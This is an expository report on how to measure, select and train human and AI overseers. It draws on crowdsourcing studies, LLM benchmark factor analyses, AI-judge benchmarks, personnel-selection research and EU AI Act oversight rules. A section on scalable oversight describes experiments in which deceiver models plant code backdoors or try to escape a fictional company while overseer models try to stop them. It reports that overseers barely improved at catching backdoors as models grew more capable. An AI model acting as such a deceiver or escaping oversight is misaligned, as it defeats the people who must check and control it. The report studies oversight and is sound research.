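The data must identify each rater, include verdicts by the same raters on at least two types of task, and have either known answers or several raters per output. If the answers are known, the analyst can calculate each rater's d′ (ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones) and c (readiness to object) for each task type.

If the correct answers aren't known, the analyst has to estimate them from the verdicts. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each output, such as the majority verdict, and uses these to estimate how often each rater flags flawed outputs and how often they flag sound ones. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

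The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time calls an output flawed, and two who are right 60% of the time call it sound. The odds in favour of the first rater's verdict are 9 to 1, and the odds in favour of the other two raters' verdict are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common, the probability that the output is flawed is 9 / (9 + 2.25), or 80%.

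The estimated rates are hit rates and false-alarm rates, so they convert directly into d′ and c. The analyst should fit the model to each task type separately, because fitting it to all of them together assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every type, which is what the analysis is meant to test.

If raters judged different outputs, a model that also estimates difficulty, like Riedl and Weidmann's, may work better. *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (2022) proposes such a model for people who label data online.

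The last step is to correlate raters' d′ across task types, with and without a correction for unreliability.

### Which public datasets would allow it

The human judgements for MT-Bench, a public set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots, come closest. They include the identity of each rater and cover eight kinds of question, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. But about 60 raters made roughly 3,300 judgements, or about seven per rater for each kind of question. Under the earlier assumptions, in which 20 items give a reliability of 0.50, seven items would give about 0.26. Even if the underlying skills correlated at 0.50, the observed correlation would be about 0.13, which would take more than 400 people to detect. The raters also chose the better of two answers, both of which may have been wrong.

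PRISM, another public dataset, links ratings of AI responses to 1,500 individual participants. They held their own conversations with the models, often about values or controversial subjects, so their ratings are mostly preferences with no right answer to score against.

Ordinary crowd work, in which people do small online tasks for pay, also offers few suitable datasets. Sun, Wang and colleagues found no public dataset that recorded both workers' results in several domains and their progress in training, so they made two (*Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, 2024). In the first, 27 people answered yes-or-no questions about photographs of elephants, clownfish, planes and petunias. In the second, 35 people did the same for red foxes and three kinds of flower.

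Sun and colleagues released their data, so anyone can correlate the scores, but the results will be imprecise. With 27 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.61. Some of the tests also measured ability poorly. I estimate from the published averages and spreads that the ten-question tests had a reliability of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for elephants and planes, about 0.2 for petunias before training, and close to zero for clownfish, on which people averaged 88%.

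The study by Abu Ahmad and colleagues can't be reused in this way because each rater judged only one field, and no statistical method can recover a correlation between two tasks if nobody did both. The same problem arises whenever researchers recruit separately for each task. For example, *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compared two ways of asking people how sentences relate to each other, using 199 workers for one and a separate group of 43 for the other.

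### Missing raters and majority answers

Even when raters did several tasks, screening may already have removed the weakest. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), workers took a qualification test before judging summaries, and only those who made at most one mistake on each part could continue. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a test, and 145 passed and did at least some of the work. Such screening can shrink or even reverse the correlation between raters' performance on different tasks.

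That study of medical abstracts also shows how misleading workers' scores can be when they are based on only a few abstracts. The average score across all workers was 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.130. Among workers who had done more than ten abstracts, the average was almost the same (0.767), but the standard deviation was only 0.078. Much of the apparent variation in the full group was probably luck.

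Using the majority verdict as the right answer is a problem because it rewards conformity. Suppose three people judge each output, and two of them are each right 80% of the time. A third who is equally good will match the majority 84% of the time, and one who guesses at random will match it 66% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards the majority.

Scoring raters by majority vote is least reliable for subtle flaws, which matter most in oversight. If two raters each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, a third rater who notices it will be marked wrong 49% of the time, and one who misses it will be marked right 91% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method doesn't solve this, since it assumes that errors are independent and tends to treat a common mistake as the truth. Conformity can also create a false common factor, because people who give conventional answers will appear accurate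 on every type of task.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' accuracy, measured by whether a majority of other workers accepted their answers, changed very little over long periods. This stability would encourage an employer who wants to rely on past records, but the lasting trait could be conventionality. *RAVEL* rewarded conformity more directly by choosing the five experts who agreed most with the others to re-check all the annotations it released. This procedure would probably have excluded an expert who noticed problems the others missed.

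The best remedy is to include some outputs with known answers in every task type and score raters on those alone.

### Does good work on one task predict good work on another?

*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two tasks on photographs of cattle. In the easy task, workers looked for a balloon-like membrane that appears when a cow is about to give birth. In the hard task, they judged whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the image. Some groups first had to pass a short test on one of the tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the labels after the researchers combined three workers' answers for each image.

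| Workers | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Had the platform's "Masters" badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

Screening with the easy test improved results on the hard task about 60% as much as screening with the hard test did. On the easy task, the hard test worked better than the easy test. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may partly measure diligence. The badge, which the platform awards for good work in general, was associated with the worst results on the hard task.

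The screened groups had only 16 to 26 workers each, so a few unusual people could have produced these differences. The published significance tests compare thousands of labels, so they don't rule this out. The two tasks were also much more alike than checking code and checking an essay.

Sun and colleagues used workers' scores in earlier domains to help choose the best people for a new one. This raised the average accuracy of the people chosen from 77.1% to 78.1% in the first dataset, where a perfect choice would have given 91.4%, and from 94.4% to 95.0% in the second. Scores from earlier domains therefore helped little, although the samples were tiny and the earlier tests unreliable.

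In *A Capability Requirements Approach for Predicting Worker Performance in Crowdsourcing*, ul Hassan and Curry had people check claims about film actors against Wikipedia, which is close to oversight, and also compare photographs and extract information from articles. Only 17 people did all three tasks. When the researchers used workers' past accuracy to predict their new answers in information extraction, they were right 48% of the time if the past work was also extraction and 51% if it was fact-checking. These similar rates don't show that individual differences carried over between tasks, because they depend heavily on how hard each task was and there is no comparison with predictions that ignore who the worker is.

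Other researchers have tried to predict the quality of people's work from tests of mental ability. *Cognition-based Task Routing* (Feldman and Bernstein, 2014) reported preliminary results suggesting that such tests improve predictions. In *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues then gave 24 people eight cognitive tests and eight typical crowdsourcing tasks, such as proofreading and identifying birds. People's average scores on the tests and on the tasks correlated at 0.89.

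The individual tasks may have been less closely related than the 0.89 correlation between the two averages suggests, because averaging removes much of the luck and much of what is specific to each task. If all sixteen scores had correlated with each other at only 0.30, the averages would still have correlated at 0.77. A correlation of 0.89 between the averages implies a correlation of about 0.50 between single scores, and that estimate is uncertain because there were only 24 people.

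*CrowdCog* (Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues, 2020) followed up the team's earlier work with a larger experiment and found a weaker relationship. Among 102 crowd workers, average scores on five short cognitive tests correlated at 0.47 with average scores on five tasks. By the same calculation, correlations of only about 0.15 between single scores would produce this result. Workers who scored well on proofreading also tended to score well on transcription, and the same was true of sentiment analysis and counting, which suggests group factors.

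In *CrowdCog*, 574 workers did classification, counting, transcription and sentiment analysis. Using cognitive tests to assign the tasks improved performance by 5% to 20% compared with generic or random assignment. The gain could have come from matching people to the tasks that suited them, or from giving more of the work to people who were better at every task. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing CrowdCog with a system that ranks workers on a single overall score.

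Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Mo and colleagues used workers' records on one kind of question to estimate their accuracy on another. The method worked, but its only test on real data involved a single pair of tasks.

Diligence probably accounts for some of the transfer in all of these studies. Some crowd workers rush through tasks for the money, and they will score badly on everything. An employer that has already dismissed such people should expect less transfer among the overseers who remain.

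## Whether AI models used as overseers have a general skill

Developers also use AI models as overseers, because people can't read everything that models produce. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges as the only way to evaluate safety at scale. A developer who has seen a model catch bugs in code may also want it to check arguments or medical answers, and needs to know whether it will be good at those tasks too.

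It is easier to test for a general oversight skill in models than in people. The same model can take every test and judge thousands of items without getting tired. If each item starts a fresh conversation, practice and item order don't affect the results. Effort is hard to separate from skill in people, but it can be partly controlled in models, since many let the user choose how much they reason before answering. The main difficulty is that few companies make leading models, so samples are small. With 13 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

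### The general factor in benchmark scores

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied older and smaller models, which are plentiful. They downloaded test scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered arithmetic problems, mathematical knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and subjects such as law and health. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.99. The table compares the results with typical figures for people.

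| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Variance explained by the general factor | 66% | 40% to 50% |
| Share of total-score variance that is general (ωh) | 0.94 | Mid to high 0.80s |

Part of the difference is that the models' tests were long and reliable, with a median of 300 questions and a median reliability of 0.97. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, which had about 50 questions or fewer, the average correlation was still 0.63.

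Parallel analysis suggested a single dimension, but the one-factor model fitted poorly: its fit index was 0.81, and the researchers wanted at least 0.95. A model with a general factor and a group factor for knowledge and reading fitted well once the researchers allowed for three pairs of tests that were unusually alike.

A factor among models also means something different from a factor among people. Many shared models are modified versions of the same few originals, and most developers train on similar text, so 591 models are much weaker evidence than 591 unrelated people. Ilić and Gignac removed the last batch of near-copies by comparing names and sizes, which would miss closely related models with different names. They got similar results from two larger samples, but those contained more near-copies.

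The models also varied enormously in size, and size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Such a wide range can raise the correlations between tests, as it would in a sample of people that included both children and adults. A developer choosing an overseer would consider only the best few models, and the correlations between tests could be far lower among those. For example, if general ability accounts for 73% of the variance in every test, the tests correlate at 0.73 in the full sample. If the standard deviation of general ability is only a third as large among the candidates, and their specific skills vary as much as before, that correlation falls to 0.23.

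Finally, developers decide which abilities to improve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimated 18 abilities for each of 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length made them better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, inferring what other people think. The researchers warn that the factors found in such data depend strongly on which models and benchmarks the data include. Ilić and Gignac's data come from March 2024, so the factor they found may not describe current models. Training a model heavily on code review could also weaken the link between checking code and checking anything else.

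### Does overseeing skill follow general capability?

The 12 tests measure how well models answer questions, and checking someone else's answer may be a different skill. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared the two directly. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a deceiver, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

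overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((deceiver's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points above the deceiver should win about 10 games in 11. The measure of general capability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This measure is imperfect because voters may prefer an answer for its style.

They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once no better play was possible. The slope of the rising part shows how many points of overseeing skill come with each point of general capability.

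| Game | What the overseer does | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Deceiver's rating as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Barely rises | Rises steeply |
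| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

General capability helped overseers in three of the four games and made little difference in the other. Even within debate, it helped with three sets of questions but hardly at all with a fourth.

The result for code is the most worrying, but it may reflect the rules of the game more than overseers' ability to check code. A deceiver wins only if its backdoor works and the overseer misses it. Weaker deceivers often wrote backdoors that didn't work, so they lost those games regardless of the overseer's skill. When a backdoor did work, more capable deceivers were no better at hiding it. Engels and colleagues also note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person.

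The success rate of oversight depended heavily on the game. Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the trusted overseer in general capability, if developers could use a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The best achievable rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code and 9.4% for the wargame.

Overseeing skill rises with general capability in several games, which implies that it is partly general, but perhaps only because general capability contributes to it in each game. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with overseeing skill in both Mafia and debate. The two skills would then correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) even if they had nothing else in common. To find a separate overseeing skill, an experimenter would have to check whether models that oversee better than their general capability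 predicts in one game also do so in the others. If they don't, a developer could choose overseers by their scores on ordinary benchmarks, and would need special tests only for tasks like Backdoor Code, where those scores are poor predictors of overseeing skill.

### Benchmarks for AI judges

Benchmarks for AI judges are a natural place to look for correlations between task types if they publish each model's scores separately for code, mathematics and other subjects. Overall scores or averages across judges are much less useful.

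Average scores show that success on one kind of judging doesn't guarantee success on another. According to research that Alloula and colleagues cite, strong models agree with people on standard benchmarks about as well as people agree with each other. But when judges had to take supplied context into account, the best one, OpenAI's o1, was right only about 55% of the time. The second task may simply have been harder. As with human raters, a lower average doesn't show whether the judges' ranking changed.

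Alloula and colleagues' own experiments suggest a way AI judges could appear to have a general skill without having one. The researchers asked 13 models to judge whether users' requests were safe, varying the definition of safety and the information supplied. Explaining recent slang improved the judges' scores by about 10%. But the judges rarely changed their verdicts to fit a new definition of safety, and examples with deliberately swapped labels had little effect on most judges.

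The judges seem to apply a standard they learned in training, regardless of their instructions. If most benchmarks use roughly that standard, the models that follow it most closely will do well on all of them, and scores will correlate across benchmarks. A company with different rules, such as a publisher that allows violence in fiction, could pick the top scorer and still get poor verdicts.

### Judging research proposals

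*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that judging can lag behind general capability. It tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts prefer. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal over the other.

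The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Even Fable 5's score of 60% could be luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It also rose from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where the model scored one proposal at a time. But both versions used the same 92 pairs, so the two results aren't independent.

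The lowest-scoring model chose the experts' preferred proposal about 41% of the time. This below-chance score could be luck, since the test is short, or it could mean that the model tends to prefer what the experts dislike.

Each proposal answered a question. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how well it did so, but the models often favoured the proposal that answered the question better. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This suggests that some of the models' errors came from applying the wrong standard, as Alloula and colleagues also found with safety judgements.

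The experts are also an unreliable standard. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time, both might have done better.

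*TastyBench* used a different standard, how quickly papers gather citations, and found frontier models quite bad at predicting it from summaries. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. Still, two tests with different weaknesses both suggest that models' judgement of research is poor compared with their other abilities.

### Supervising agents as they work

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI supervisors on a more practical job: overseeing small AI agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it with another action, but could intervene only once per run. The researchers then restored the simulation to the point of intervention and ran it five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the agent's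 original one, letting the agent continue from there. The score is the change in the agent's success rate from the supervisor's action, in percentage points, minus 5 points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Interventions in 25 successful runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 21.7 |
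| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 18.1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, effectively tied for the lead. It scored significantly higher than one of the three supervisors below it.

The table also shows that the supervisors barely differed in d′, which measures how well they told failing runs from successful ones. DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in exactly the same number of each. DeepSeek scored higher because its interventions worked more often. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or look up an order, after which the agent could still make its original mistake. DeepSeek's advantage therefore matters only for overseers who have to fix problems themselves.

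Canale and Soulis had four models do two oversight jobs. In one, the model supervised an agent's runs live. In the other, it saw the whole of a failed run, was told that the run had failed, and could replace any one action. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better at the second job, improving the agent's success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models showed no clear difference. Scores on the two jobs correlate at 0.38, but four models are far too few to tell whether the skills are related.

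Thirteen models took the test of diagnosing failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, came 8th and 12th. Their low ranks are only weak evidence that overseeing skill doesn't follow general capability, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking also had a split-half reliability of only 0.47, so a second test of the same skill could easily put the models in a different order.

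The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, because at that setting they tended to use up their output allowance before answering. When the researchers gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a larger allowance and the highest setting, its score rose from 32.3 to 47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. A developer comparing AI overseers therefore has to test each one at the setting it will use in practice.

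## Choosing and training overseers

Suppose a manager has 100 applicants for ten jobs checking code and mathematics. Each applicant takes a 30-item code-checking test with a reliability of 0.60, and the manager hires the ten highest scorers. The ten hires will probably check code better than the average applicant, but how much better they check mathematics depends on how closely the two skills are related.

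### What one test gains

The top 10% of scores on a bell curve average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that is luck, so the expected advantage in true skill is smaller:

gain in code = √reliability × average test score of those hired = √0.60 × 1.755 = 1.36

gain in mathematics = 1.36 × correlation between the two true skills

If the skills correlate at 0.50, the gain in mathematics is 0.68 standard deviations. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger correlations. Its last two columns show the average of the gains in code and mathematics if each applicant can check 60 items instead of 30.

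| Correlation between the skills | Gain in mathematics from the 30-item code test | Hires who beat the average applicant at mathematics | Average gain, 60 code items | Average gain, 30 items of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 61% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 77% | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 91% | 1.37 | 1.42 |

If skill in code and skill in mathematics have a correlation of 0.8, one test is enough. Replacing half of the code items with mathematics adds only 0.05 to the average gain, which may not justify the work of writing a mathematics test. At 0.5, the split test raises the gain in mathematics from 0.76 to 1.26 but lowers the gain in code from 1.52 to 1.26. At 0.2, almost four in ten of the people hired on code alone would be worse at mathematics than the average applicant.

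Research on other abilities suggests that the true correlations between oversight skills are about 0.25 to 0.6. A manager should therefore test applicants on each kind of work they will do, unless better evidence shows that the skills are more closely related.

### Which kind of test to use

These gains depend on the test measuring the skill the job requires. Personnel psychologists check this by correlating test scores with later job performance, and call this correlation the test's validity. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average validities for many kinds of test. The table lists the ones most relevant to hiring overseers. The gains are the validities multiplied by 1.755.

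| Test | Average validity | Validity exceeded in about 90% of settings | Gain from hiring the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| General mental ability | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

A work sample has applicants do a piece of the job, so a planted-error test is a work sample for overseers. The gain from work samples here is 0.58, less than half of the 1.36 in the example. This is partly because these validities are for overall job performance, which includes qualities such as reliability and getting on with colleagues, and partly because a test is never a perfect copy of the job. If a planted-error test had a correlation of 0.33 with catching errors at work, hiring the top 10% would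 gain 0.58 standard deviations in code, and probably less in mathematics.

Psychologists disagree about how well general mental ability predicts job performance. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, which made ability tests look like one of the best ways to choose staff. The dispute is about range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when low scorers are missing from the sample. About 80% of the validity studies tested current employees, and researchers then adjusted the correlations upward to estimate what they would have found among applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that these adjustments were far too large. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire these employees, so the range of scores had probably narrowed little, but researchers based the adjustments on studies where it had narrowed a lot.

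Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues assumed this without checking the data. In the US Employment Service studies that supply most of the evidence, employees' scores did vary less than the working population's. Correcting for this narrower spread gives validities from 0.39 for unskilled jobs to 0.74 for professional and managerial ones. The uncorrected correlations were 0.13 and 0.32, so the corrections account for more than half of each figure.

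More recent evidence mostly favours the lower estimates. *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) traced some of the overestimation to comparing employees with national norms instead of recent local applicants. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average validity of 0.22 after corrections. But *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still supports using such tests.

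A planted-error test seems the best main test for overseers, even though it isn't at the top of the table. It is the only option that shows whether applicants can find flaws in the kind of output they will check.

The other tests can still help. A short test of subject knowledge can screen out applicants who know too little to check the material. In a structured interview, where all applicants get the same questions, the manager could ask applicants how they would check a particular output. An ability test is most useful for choosing trainees because, as Sackett and colleagues point out, work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit people who will learn the job after they are hired.

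Self-reports are the weakest way to choose overseers, because people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely predict their test scores and applicants have a reason to exaggerate.

### Fairness between groups of applicants

A test can be a good predictor and still exclude most applicants from some groups. Sackett and colleagues report average differences between Black and White Americans' scores, though some of the data come from people who weren't applicants. White people scored higher by 0.79 standard deviations on general ability tests, 0.67 on work samples, 0.54 on job knowledge tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. Black people scored slightly higher on conscientiousness questionnaires.

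A strict cut-off magnifies these differences. Suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that 10% of White applicants pass. With the average difference for work samples, only about 2.5% of Black applicants would pass, a quarter of the White rate. If the cut-off let half of White applicants through, 25% of Black applicants would pass, half the White rate. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination.

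Selection may work nearly as well without the ability test. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) compared combinations of six selection methods and concluded that dropping general ability tests usually has little or no effect on validity but substantially reduces the gap in hiring rates between groups. Reaching a hiring-rate ratio of 0.80 still lowered validity somewhat. The six methods didn't include work samples, so the result doesn't show that a planted-error test would be fair.

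A manager can make a hiring test fairer by removing anything the job doesn't require. A code test that makes applicants read long instructions quickly will disadvantage people who read English slowly, even if they check code well. The manager should also compare people from different groups who had the same test score. If people from one group catch more errors at work, the test has underrated them, and a single cut-off will reject some who would have done better than some of those hired.

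### Test length and the cut-off

Longer tests are more reliable, but the manager could use the same effort to test more people. Suppose the manager can afford to collect 3,000 verdicts and hire ten people.

| Applicants | Items each | Reliability | Share hired | Gain in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.75 | 20% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.60 | 10% | 1.36 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.43 | 5% | 1.35 |

Thirty items is a reasonable length here, since finding another 100 applicants would cost money with no benefit. Thirty items would take a little over an hour at the pace of Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

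Testing in two stages is better. If all 100 applicants check 15 items and the top half then check another 30, the total is still 3,000 verdicts, but the manager chooses the final ten from their results on 45 items each. The gain rises to about 1.45, because very few of the best applicants are in the bottom half after 15 items. The second stage could also use a different task type if the job requires it.

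If the applicants are weak, even some of the top 10% might miss most of the flaws. The manager also needs a minimum standard, such as a d′ that corresponds to an acceptable number of missed errors at the job's usual false-alarm rate. The manager can set this standard by giving the test to current overseers whose work is known to be good.

The minimum score should allow for luck. In the example, applicants who score 2 standard deviations above the mean will average only 1.2 above it on a second test of the same length. The manager should retest applicants who score just above the minimum before relying on them. The minimum should apply to d′, not to the number of flaws caught.

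### Checking whether the selection worked

To check whether the hiring test worked, the manager can plant errors in the new overseers' ordinary work and score their verdicts. Their results will look disappointing at first, because their high scores on the hiring test were partly luck that doesn't carry over. The ten people hired averaged 1.755 standard deviations above other applicants on that test, but they should average only about 1.05 on an equally reliable measure at work, without having become any worse.

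Checking whether the highest scorers among the ten also do best at work is nearly useless. If the measure at work has a reliability of 0.60 and depends on exactly the same skill, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.60 among all applicants but only about 0.29 among the top 10%. The manager would need almost 90 hires to detect the smaller correlation. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues endorse correcting for this kind of shrinkage when researchers have the necessary information. A manager who keeps every applicant's score will have that information, but the correction can't make up for having only ten people.

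A better check is to hire a few of the rejected applicants at random and have someone else review their verdicts. If the test works, the ten people chosen by score should do better on the planted errors by more than one standard deviation, a difference that groups of ten are usually large enough to show. An employer unwilling to hire rejected applicants could pay them for a day of trial work instead.

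### How AI developers screen raters

AI developers have described tests of this kind, but they scored applicants mainly on whether they agreed with the developer. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model that learned from human ratings, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. It assessed applicants on how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, how well they wrote answers themselves, and which groups' sensitive speech they said they could recognise. It aimed for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking.

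In 2023, Meta described a longer process for its Llama 2 models. Applicants took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, then tests of how well they applied Meta's guidelines. One of the guideline tests had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and applicants had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. It had about as many items as the example, but the right answers were the team's preferences rather than known errors.

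Neither paper shows that people's screening scores predicted how accurately they later judged outputs. OpenAI did hire a separate group from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether its results held for people whose ratings hadn't trained the model. The screened raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time and the unscreened ones about 77%. This gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent, but it doesn't show that screening failed, since agreement doesn't measure accuracy and OpenAI may have wanted raters who noticed things that others didn't.

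The best evidence that screening improves accuracy comes from simpler tasks. In Morinaga and colleagues' study of cattle photographs, people who passed a short test tended to label more accurately, even on the task that the test didn't cover. A developer could run the same comparison with its own raters by adding outputs with known errors to the screening test and to later work.

### Whether training carries over to other task types

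Training can help people find errors of the kind they practised on. In a trial of peer reviewers by Schroter and colleagues, trained reviewers found about three of the nine major errors in the next paper they reviewed, while untrained reviewers found about two. The difference was roughly half a standard deviation. All the papers reported medical trials, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help with anything else.

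Some general rules of reasoning carry over between subjects. In 1991, Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught people that small samples are unreliable, using examples from either sports or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well on problems from both subjects. Two weeks later, they did worse on the subject they hadn't practised, but still better than people without the training. An equivalent for overseers might be a rule like "look for the step that the argument skips", which applies to both proofs and essays.

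Exercising a general mental ability seems to work much less well. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined many meta-analyses of brain training, music lessons, chess and similar activities. After they allowed for placebo effects and unpublished failures, the average benefit to skills unlike the practised one was about zero. If this applies to oversight, practice at checking code will help an overseer check attempts at persuasion only to the extent that the two tasks use the same methods and the overseer recognises this.

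A trainer could also mistake a change in response bias for transfer. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data on online games that teach players the tricks of misinformation. They found that the games had made players more inclined to call all headlines false, including true ones, but no better at telling them apart. The games had therefore seemed to make people better at spotting false headlines. A course in catching bugs could likewise make people suspicious of every essay. They would catch more misleading arguments, and an experimenter who didn't count false alarms would report that the training had transferred.

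An experiment to settle the question would train half the participants on code, give the other half unrelated training of the same length, and test everyone on persuasion before and after. If the code training improves true skill at checking persuasion by 0.3 standard deviations, the measured difference would be about 0.23 on a test with a reliability of 0.60. Detecting that takes around 290 people per group, or about 190 if the experimenter uses the pre-training scores to reduce noise.

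Until someone runs such an experiment, a manager should train people on each kind of output they will check and explain the methods that apply to several kinds. Selection still matters even with good training, because the gap between talented and ordinary people may stay as wide as before, as it did in Gray and colleagues' study of AI-generated faces.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require competent overseers for some AI systems. The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The July 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers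 and deployers*.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design their systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on the system too much. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

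These duties don't apply yet because the amendments, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

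A broader duty on AI literacy already applies to organisations that supply or use any AI system, but the same amendments weakened it. Under the new Article 4, organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

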